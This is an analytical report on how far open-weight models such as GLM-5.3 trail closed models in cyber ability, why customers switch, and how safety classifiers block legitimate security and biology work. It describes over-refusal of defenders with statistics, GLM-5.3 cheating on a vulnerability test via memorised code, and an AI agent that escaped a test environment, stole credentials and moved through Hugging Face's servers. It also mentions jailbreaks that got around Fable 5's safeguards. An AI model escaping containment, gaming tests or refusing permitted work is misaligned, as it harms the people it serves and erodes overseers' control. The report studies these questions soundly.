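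Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model dangerous. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to write exploits was more than twice its predecessor's. In September CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

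*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It concluded that GLM-5.3 is also strong at this. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that unrestricted models are dangerous. However, an independent test supports the finding that GLM-5.3 can build exploits. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

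*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 scored on the cyber version of Epoch AI's index where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Anthropic's comparison implies a gap of five months, but the difference may come from the starting date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for weeks. Six to seven months before October was March or April, close to when Mythos Preview was announced.

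The lag seems longer for attacks with many stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios in which it had to plan an attack, move between machines and recover from failures. The model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the company first saw the same progression in closed models with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. This gap and GLM-5.2's stall in the British test suggest that a limit on running whole attacks can remain effective for longer than a limit on the separate steps.

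### Biology

There is no comparable published estimate in months for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, considers GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on cyber and biology tasks, but the article does not give a date or name a matching closed model. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. GLM-5.2 matches closed models on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology, but a multiple-choice exam is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

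AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, and Epoch AI's other work shows that the lag can vary. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, compared with an average of four months in general ability earlier in the year. Hacking may be unusually easy to practise, because a computer can check at once whether an exploit works, while a biology experiment can take weeks. The biology lag could therefore be longer than the cyber lag, but nobody has shown that it is.

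### The software around the model

To do long tasks, a model needs other software, often called a harness or scaffold. The harness controls what the model reads, runs its commands, returns the results and determines when to stop. A weaker model in a good harness can beat a stronger model in a poor one.

Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested AI systems on one class of flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 32%. Claude Code is software built around a Claude model, so Semgrep compared two combinations of model and software. The result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is the better model, or that it would do better at finding other flaws. But for someone who wants to find that class of flaw, the combination matters more than the model alone. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports this result and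 a similar one from the security company Graphistry, which found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks.

Developers of open-weight models can also use their rivals' software. Zhipu, for example, tested *GLM-5.3* on ExploitBench inside Claude Code, according to the model card. Zhipu ran each task three times and gave the model credit for everything it achieved in any run. If one run crashes the target program and another reads its memory, the model gets credit for both. The resulting score is at least as high as the average of the three runs, so it isn't comparable with a score from single runs.

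Smaller testing choices also affect the scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

### Unreleased models and copying

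Published estimates of the lag compare models that outsiders can test. Developers of closed models often have stronger ones that they haven't released, so Edwards and Emberson think their estimate probably understates the true gap. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, and they estimate that Fable 5 was released 114 days after Mythos finished training. Developers of open-weight models also test them before release, so only the difference between the closed and open-weight delays should be added to the lag.

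Memorised answers can also distort the scores. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code from training, which it could compare with the altered version. Irregular has seen closed models do this as well, so memorisation makes both groups look better at finding new flaws than they are. Its effect on the lag between them is unclear.

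One way to catch up quickly is distillation, in which a developer sends a closed model a large number of requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than working out independently how to get good answers. Graphistry suggested that Zhipu had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission, but this remains unproven, and Zhipu did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

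Distillation shortens the lag to the extent that it passes on real ability, but it makes the lag look shorter than it is if the distilled model does better on tests than on other work. A White House memorandum of April 2026 took the second view, saying that distilled models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and gave GLM-5.1's cyber abilities as an example.

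Zhipu's GLM-5.3 suggests that restricting access to a closed model doesn't stop others from catching up with it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which should have made its outputs hard to collect. Zhipu still produced a model with similar abilities within months, partly by training it on cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model may also have learned from other closed models that were on general sale.

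### How long can a limit deny an ability?

A safety limit on a closed model can keep an ability from the public at most until an open-weight model with the same ability is released. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released the related Fable 5 in June. The weights of GLM-5.3 were due at the end of August. If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, Anthropic's restrictions could keep that ability from the public for less than five months, with the classifiers on Fable 5 accounting for less than three of them.

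The bound depends on which ability the limit blocks. For the vulnerability work in the Amazon researchers' exercise, it was zero from the start because many weaker models could already do that work. In July, the best closed models could also gain full control of a target program, but Kimi K3 could not, so the bound for that ability was still above zero.

The period can end early if somebody gets around the limit, steals the weights or finds another closed model that doesn't have it.

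The next lag may also differ from past ones. The threshold method can measure a gap only after an open-weight model has closed it, so the longest gaps are missing from its results until they close. In July AISI warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and, by Anthropic's account, had much of the same ability. A developer planning a new cyber limit in late 2026 should therefore expect it to keep an ability from everyone for perhaps four to eight months.

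## Are customers switching, and why?

In 2025, most customers kept using closed models even where an open-weight model was cheaper and scored higher on tests. Many switched to open-weight models in the first half of 2026, at least among the software developers whose use is easiest to observe. Companies that have explained why they switched mostly cite cost. The number of customers who left because of safety limits is much harder to determine, because usage data show which model a customer chose but not why.

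### The 2025 puzzle

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, recorded how many tokens each model on the marketplace OpenRouter processed every day from May to September 2025, and the lowest price any host charged for it. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue. Their tokens cost about six times as much on average as those of open-weight models, although open-weight models scored around 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science questions.

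Some customers' choices are hard to explain by price and quality. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones.

Researchers estimated the money at stake by simulating a switch. For each closed model in each week of the summer, they looked for an open-weight model that was both cheaper and better on a given test. If there was one, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it and counted the price difference as a saving. The median saving was 70.6% of what customers had spent. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures implied a worldwide market of $35.1 billion in 2025, and 70.6% of that is about $25 billion.

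That figure probably overstates what customers could have saved. It applies a pattern from one marketplace to the whole market, though that marketplace handled just under 1% of it. The simulation also assumes that the open-weight model would need as many tokens as the closed one for the same work, but some need many more. Nagle and Yue point out that customers could have made part of the saving by moving to newer, cheaper closed models. They treat the $25 billion as a measure of how much customers valued things other than price and test scores.

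The paper lists ten possible explanations for why customers stay with closed models, but its data can't show which ones matter. Some would be good reasons to stay. Tests may miss qualities that matter in daily use, moving may cost more than it saves, and a large supplier can be held liable when something goes wrong. Others involve habit or error. Customers may not know that a better model exists, or may wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors. Safety appears only as one of the qualities that tests may miss and in which closed models may be better.

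Ignorance and habit should fade as cheap models become better known. A bank's need for a supplier it can sue will last longer.

### The shift in 2026

Taboga estimated the weekly use on OpenRouter of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The table gives tokens in trillions.

| Week beginning | Closed models from the four US developers | All other models | Share of the four US developers |
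|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four developers' share barely moved for a year and then fell by 39 percentage points in six months. Their closed models still processed almost three times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January, but use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold over the same period. Some of that growth probably came from work that nobody would have paid a closed developer to do, so the fall in share overstates how much business the four developers lost.

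Open-weight models had at most 77% of the tokens in July, because that figure covers "all other models", including closed ones from smaller developers. The week was also favourable for open-weight models because Moonshot had released Kimi K3 four days before it began.

Open-weight models have lost ground before. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that their share on OpenRouter rose until August 2025 and then fell to 25% by December, after xAI released a cheap closed model for programming. But the 2026 shift toward open-weight models extends beyond OpenRouter. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway to many models. Open-weight models processed 7% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times.

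Customers of services like OpenRouter switch models more readily than most. OpenRouter gives them hundreds of models through one connection, and many joined to try different ones. Demirer and colleagues describe the customers as disproportionately young companies and startups, and programming accounts for nearly half of the tokens. Large organisations with security concerns often buy directly from the developer, and those purchases don't appear in the data. The data also omits open-weight models that companies run on their own computers, so it misses some switching.

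This bias made the 2025 finding stronger. If people who could switch very easily stayed with closed models, as Nagle and Yue argue, other customers were probably even less likely to leave. The same bias makes the 2026 figures weaker evidence about the whole market, because people who can switch easily are the first to move when a cheaper model becomes good enough.

Token share is also a poor guide to revenue. If closed tokens still cost six times as much as the others, the four developers' 23% of tokens would have brought in about 64% of customer spending. That would be a large drop from the 96% that closed models took in 2025, but still most of the market.

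### Companies that have moved

In June 2026, the American AI startup Lindy switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a CNBC report.

Larger companies have moved part of their AI work to open models. The telecommunications company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models, 机器之心 reports. It wants to reach 70% within a year. AT&T trains the models further on its own data, and on some tasks they then match or outperform closed models. The dating app Tinder estimated in January that it would spend about $1 million on AI in 2026. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it has begun sending some of its ordinary users' requests to open-weight models. *Cheaper,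 open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is also switching to Chinese models to reduce costs.

Companies that save a lot have more reason to talk about it, so these examples don't show how common such moves are. People who work with many companies are more cautious. Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp in August that open-weight models were one of the three subjects clients raised most, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point". Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense platform Ramp, said that business spending on these models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate. He had seen adoption jump when a new Chinese model attracted attention.

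Several of the companies Kulp interviewed were still experimenting. SmartBear, which makes software for IT departments, was testing whether it could save money by sending some requests to open-weight models. Smartsheet, which sells work-management software, still used mostly Anthropic and Amazon models and was only exploring the alternatives.

The sources disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a company moves 40% of its tokens from a closed model to an open-weight one that costs a sixth as much. It will still spend 90% of its AI budget on the closed model. Kharazian tracks spending, so he would see a small change, while Vercel and OpenRouter count tokens and would see a large one.

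### How sensitive are customers to price?

Economists measure price sensitivity with an elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price. Estimates for AI models differ widely because researchers have compared different things.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that across different models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. But cheaper models are often weaker, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of price from that of quality. Demirer and colleagues removed most of that problem by comparing hosts that sold the same open-weight model. A host that charged 10% less processed about 11% more tokens. Some of that difference may be automatic, because OpenRouter's software favours cheaper hosts unless the customer chooses one.

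Neither estimate shows how many customers would leave a closed model for an open one. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University thesis, comes closer. Lisk sorted each developer's models into classes, such as flagship and value models, and tracked the price and use of each class for 27 weeks up to February 2026. A class lost about 8% of its use when its price rose 10%.

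Few of the customers who switched models moved between closed and open ones. When the price of a closed class rose by 10%, use of another closed class rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of an open class rose by less than 0.1%. Price increases for open classes showed the same pattern. Lisk estimates that the effect was about 15 times as large within each group as between them, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 49. A closed developer that raised its price slightly in 2025 would therefore have lost customers mainly to other closed developers.

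Lisk's data end just as the market was changing. According to 凤凰网, Chinese models averaged 4.5% of the tokens that American companies used through OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. Their share stayed above 30% every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46%. Customers' responses to small price changes may also differ from their responses to a new model that does nearly the same work for a fraction of the price.

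### Using several models at once

A customer can route blocked tasks elsewhere only if it has a second model ready, and in 2025 many companies used only one.

Demirer and colleagues found that the share of companies using more than one model in a month on Microsoft's Azure cloud service rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of those companies still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use, which suggests that they were trying out the others. Azure's most widely used models at the time all came from OpenAI, so many companies that used two models were probably still using only one developer's products.

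Fradkin (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model grew, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models was barely affected. Customers who can easily change developers may still prefer to upgrade within one developer's range.

Routing has probably become more common since then. AT&T, Tinder and the data-centre company Digital Realty now divide their work between models. Digital Realty chooses a model based on how sensitive the task is. If a task is blocked and a company hasn't set up a second model, it has to do without the task, find another way to do it, or pay to add another model.

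### What holds customers back

Many customers use a finished product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and would have to rebuild its connections to their own programs if they left. Taboga notes that developers often sell such products by subscription, so a lower price per token elsewhere may not simply save them money. Conversation histories, and the personalisation built on them, are also hard to take to another developer.

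The longer a company uses one model, the harder it can become to leave. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant. The company that makes it can see which suggestions programmers accept and reject, and uses this to improve how it tests and adapts the model. In their theoretical model, a developer may charge less at first so that customers build up experience that later keeps them from leaving. This works less well when that experience is also useful with a rival's model. Xu and colleagues don't measure how much of the experience carries over in practice.

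A new supplier may also be unable to serve everyone who wants to switch. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

Contracts matter most to banks, hospitals, law firms and public authorities. They need written commitments on how a supplier handles data, the right to audit the supplier, and someone who will pay if things go wrong. Downloading a model's weights provides none of this. A company that hosts the model can offer some of it, but may be reluctant to accept liability for a model that another company trained. On LaunchLemonade, a platform for AI agents aimed at regulated industries, Claude and ChatGPT still dominated in July, although GLM-5.2 had reached the top five.

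Rules about data can push customers either way. They may prevent a company from using a service in China, or from sending records to any outside supplier. Open-weight models have an advantage in the second case because the company can run them on its own computers. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that this is why heavily regulated businesses, such as those in finance and health care, are among the most interested in open models. Digital Realty runs an internal chat system on open-weight models and keeps some company data on private infrastructure.

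Distrust of Chinese suppliers stems partly from Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. A customer who sends confidential documents to a Chinese developer's own service therefore risks exposing them to the Chinese government. Running the same weights on an American host's computers avoids sending the documents to the developer. But Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents could intercept queries even when the organisations hosted the model themselves.

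A model hosted locally may still have biases or unsafe behaviour from its training. SmartBear's head of AI, Fitz Nowlan, thought political bias would matter little for technical tasks. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Tanium, told Kulp that Chinese models tend to perform better but was unsure whether to offer them to customers.

Some governments have restricted their own staff's use of DeepSeek. Australia banned its products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. In the United States, a bill to keep federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries had not passed by August 2026, and it would not have applied to private companies.

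These obstacles slow switching more than they prevent it. They also weaken as the possible saving grows, as Lindy's move shows.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Customers could not buy them for 19 days. In principle, this outside event is a natural experiment that lets researchers observe how customers respond when one thing changes.

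Zhipu released GLM-5.2 one to four days after the withdrawal (accounts give either 13 or 16 June), so more than one thing changed at about the same time. In its first week, according to 凤凰网, GLM-5.2's daily tokens on Vercel grew about 27-fold and the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold. On either release date, the withdrawal was in effect for that whole week.

Some of those customers may have been looking for a replacement for Fable 5. But use of a popular new model would have grown quickly from almost nothing anyway, and the head of Vercel's agent infrastructure said price had played a part. Customers grew three times as fast as tokens, so average use per customer fell by about two thirds. Many of the newcomers were probably just trying the model.

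The move to Chinese models had also begun before the withdrawal. American companies' use of them on OpenRouter had been high since February, and *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reported on 4 June that DeepSeek topped a spending tracker's "trending" list. Fable 5 had gone on sale only that month, so few customers could have depended on it yet. Customers could also fall back on older Claude models, which the order did not cover.

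A better test would compare customers who had used Fable 5 with similar customers who hadn't. Suppose open-weight models' share of use rose by 12 percentage points in the first group and by 9 in the second. Both groups could try GLM-5.2, so the withdrawal would explain only the difference of 3 points. Researchers could also check how many customers came back after 1 July. Those who left only because Fable 5 was missing had a reason to return, unlike those who left to save money.

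Market totals allow only a rough version of that check. In the week of 20 July, the four American developers still had 23% of OpenRouter's tokens, although Fable 5 had been back for almost three weeks. Its earlier absence is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of their low share. But Kimi K3 had come out in the meantime, so the totals can't show how many customers returned to Claude and then left again.

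We would learn little about the effect of safety limits even from a clean estimate of how the withdrawal affected switching. The withdrawal made two models unavailable for every purpose, while a classifier blocks only certain requests. The withdrawal also gave customers a new reason to keep a second supplier, whether or not they had ever had a request refused, because a government order could interrupt their work at short notice.

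### Leaving to save money or to escape a limit

Companies rarely say they switched because a model blocked their requests. Lindy, Tinder, AT&T and Coinbase cite cost, while Digital Realty cites security and control over its data. SmartBear's Nowlan mentioned cost, speed and the risk that an AI developer might launch a competing product. Hugging Face is an exception. It turned to GLM-5.2 because closed models refused to analyse an attack, but it moved only that job.

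Public statements may understate the effect of limits, because a company may prefer talking about savings to talking about requests that a safety filter flagged as dangerous. The econometric studies by Nagle and Yue, Lisk, and Demirer and colleagues can't correct for this, because none of them isolates switching to escape a limit. They infer demand from use, prices and model characteristics, and in such data a customer who leaves after a refusal looks the same as one who leaves to save money.

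Changing a safety limit without changing the price would make a better experiment than the June withdrawal. One candidate is the narrower biology classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2026. It greatly reduced the number of blocked biology requests but should have made little difference to customers who use Claude for accounting or customer service. If the old classifier had been driving biology customers away, their use of Fable 5 should have grown faster than other customers' after the change. Anthropic could make this comparison because it knows which accounts had requests blocked and how much they spent afterwards. It would need the customers' own records to find out where the blocked work went.

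Price and limits can also together lead a customer to switch. In the earlier hypothetical example, where switching cost $250 a month, leaving became worthwhile at eleven blocked tasks. If a marketplace like OpenRouter reduced the switching cost to $170, three would be enough. The customer might truthfully say it left to save money, even though it would have stayed if the developer had blocked nothing.

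## What do legitimate users do when a limit blocks their work?

In the best-documented cases from 2026, users gave the task that a safety limit had blocked to an open-weight model. There is little sign that they stopped using closed models for other work. A handful of published complaints can't show how common this is, and several come from people who promote open models.

### Why cybersecurity limits block defenders

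When someone publishes code that exploits a flaw in a popular program, an engineer whose company uses the program may want to know whether an attacker could adapt the code to break into the company's servers. An attacker would ask the same question. According to ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry blog post by a product engineer, Claude refuses such requests and refers the user to an older model, which also tries to refuse.

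Much security work resembles an attack. Testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and people who clean up after a break-in have to study the attacker's programs. Abilities that serve both attackers and defenders are called dual-use. Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging a power grid | Block everything |
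| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

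Some prohibited techniques have defensive uses. For example, security testers regularly try to hide from antivirus software to see whether it would catch a real intruder. Anthropic prohibits this because it considers the potential harm too great. Whether high-risk dual-use work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner has agreed to it, and a classifier can't establish either from the text of a request.

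Under the rule for finding vulnerabilities, a search counts as high-risk only if other widely available models couldn't easily find the same flaw. Some searches should therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a more capable open-weight model comes out. This is hard to apply because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has looked for it.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests to Fable 5 that are probably harmless. This safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around the safeguards, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless work inside the margin. Anthropic says this happened when the Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards in June.

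To see the downside of a wider margin, suppose users send a model 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the developer can choose between two classifier settings.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 7 | 9 |
| Harmful requests missed | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | 50 | 400 |
| Share of all requests blocked | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmless | 88% | 98% |

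Harmful requests are so rare that most blocks are mistakes under either setting. The wide margin stops two more harmful requests but mistakenly blocks 350 more legitimate ones, or 175 for each extra harmful request stopped. If each mistaken block costs the user $10, stopping each extra harmful request costs users $1,750. That is a small cost if the request would have led to a serious attack, but the money is wasted if the attacker can get the same answer from an open-weight model.

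The false positives also affect a small group of users. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 requests concern security, including the 10 harmful ones, and that all the false positives are security requests. The wide margin blocks 400 of the 490 legitimate security requests, or 82%, while the narrow one blocks about 10%. The choice of margin doesn't affect users who send the other 9,500 requests.

A developer that changes only its classifier's setting can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. To reduce both, it needs a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which takes time to develop. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, so it started with a wide safety margin.

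That margin seems to have stopped most simple attempts at misuse. The Hacker News' *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that an outside partner tried single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, along with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. The Amazon researchers did find a way around the safeguards within days of its release. Anthropic then tightened its classifier, which blocked their technique more than 99% of the time.

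### How often do safeguards block harmless work?

Anthropic has not published a false-positive rate for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. When it launched the model, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News notes that this figure includes correct blocks, so false positives affected a smaller share. But the figure is an average over all customers, most of whom never ask about security or biology, and it dates from before Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity classifier.

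The chance that a session is wrongly interrupted also rises with the number of requests in it. If a classifier wrongly blocks one request in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of an interruption is 0.1% in a session with one request and almost 5% in a session with 50. People who use a model as an agent for long tasks will therefore be blocked more often than people who ask it occasional questions.

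*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate security requests. Its 2,390 prompts came from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

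The refusal rate varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system, which means closing off ways to attack it, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused no requests to analyse logs.

The models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the student's role as a defender, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for those prompts fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as suspicious.

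Prompts that included both a claim of permission and a word like "exploit" or "payload" were refused most often, 50% of the time. But the paper's other percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts, so this figure means little. The comparison between prompts with and without a claim of permission is more reliable, because well over a hundred prompts included such a claim.

The models' refusals depended on more than single words. The researchers built statistical predictors of which prompts the models would refuse. A predictor based on a prompt's whole meaning rated a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an accepted one 83% of the time, compared with 57% for a predictor that used only attack-related words and claims of permission, and 50% for guessing. Rewording a request may therefore help less than users hope, since the meaning stays the same.

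These results don't give a refusal rate for current products. All three models date from 2024, and the study measured trained refusals, while Fable 5 also has separate classifiers. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague or generic advice as a refusal, which raises the total. But the study shows that models can refuse a large share of defensive work while refusing very little of what most people ask.

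### The Hugging Face case

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a closed model blocking a defender. An AI agent got into the company's systems through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved between several groups of internal servers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agent ran on OpenAI models that had escaped from a restricted test environment and were looking for the answers to a hacking test.

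Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff needed to work out what the agent had done and in what order, which credentials it had touched, and which actions were decoys. They used AI agents to read the whole log, which Hugging Face says took hours instead of the usual days.

The staff first sent this work to closed models, whose safeguards blocked it. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but its later technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini. Falling back from Fable to Opus would have helped little, because Opus refused too.

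Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, so Fable's refusals were false positives by Anthropic's own categories. The classifier probably reacted to the contents of the log, since a record of an attack includes the attacker's commands. The students' requests to analyse logs caused no refusals, perhaps because they contained far fewer such commands.

Hugging Face then ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), its chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned that during an attack a closed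 model may refuse to examine malicious code, or its provider may flag the customer's account. On X, he called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this argument because its business depends on open models. Four days after the company disclosed the attack, its website carried *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to running an open model for cyber defence. That interest is a reason to be cautious about the company's advice, but it casts little doubt on the refusals, since Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards block legitimate work.

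People have also used the case to argue that safety limits leave defenders weaker than attackers. AsiaOne quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, who calls this an "asymmetric disadvantage". The case supports only half of that claim, because safeguards did delay a defender during a real attack. But the attacking agent ran on OpenAI's own models during an internal test, so the case doesn't show whether criminals get better help from open-weight models.

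### Other security users

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the education company Coursera, had a similar experience soon afterwards. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he had released with Rohit Prsad. The team asked two coding agents, Claude Code (running Fable 5) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), to look for flaws in the code. Codex listed possible ways to attack the program and then refused to continue. Claude Code tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, using OpenWorker itself as the harness.

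In his letter, Ng also promotes OpenWorker and urges readers to keep defending open models in Washington. He says the review made the team more confident that the program was secure, but he doesn't report its findings or compare the open-weight models with the one Claude Code offered to use. If Fable 5 is better at finding flaws, the team may have missed some that Fable would have caught, and a clean result from a weaker model would not reveal this.

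The engineer behind ./techtipsy asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped it from continuing. Anthropic's list of benign uses includes fixing simple vulnerabilities, so this block also looks like a false positive.

Anthropic lets security professionals apply for looser limits, but the engineer objected to the conditions, saying that applicants wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from Anthropic's rules on keeping customer data, and that Anthropic may still turn them down. The wait is a nuisance for someone improving a product, but it makes the scheme useless to a company under attack unless the company applied in advance.

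Security advisers make similar complaints. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* warns that few security teams can afford to build and run the most capable models themselves, so most depend on a few providers whose safeguards can interrupt their work. It advises teams to record how often models refuse their requests and plan accordingly. Those records would be better evidence than most published complaints, which describe single incidents and leave out the requests that went through.

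In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that closed developers should offer their full cybersecurity abilities widely and rely on monitoring and a quick response to abuse. Saxe reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before they release it. The refusals at Hugging Face and OpenWorker show what defenders lose when a model refuses, but not how much attackers would gain if it didn't, so they can't settle which side would gain more from the same tool.

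### Biology

Limits on biology have affected far more of the field's work. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It explains that dangerous and useful research can involve the same steps. Scientists making live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. The company could have waited for a more precise classifier, but that would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

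Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, even when his only input was "hello!", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. He had loaded no files, so it is unclear what triggered the classifier. The average interruption rate across all sessions was below 5% at the time.

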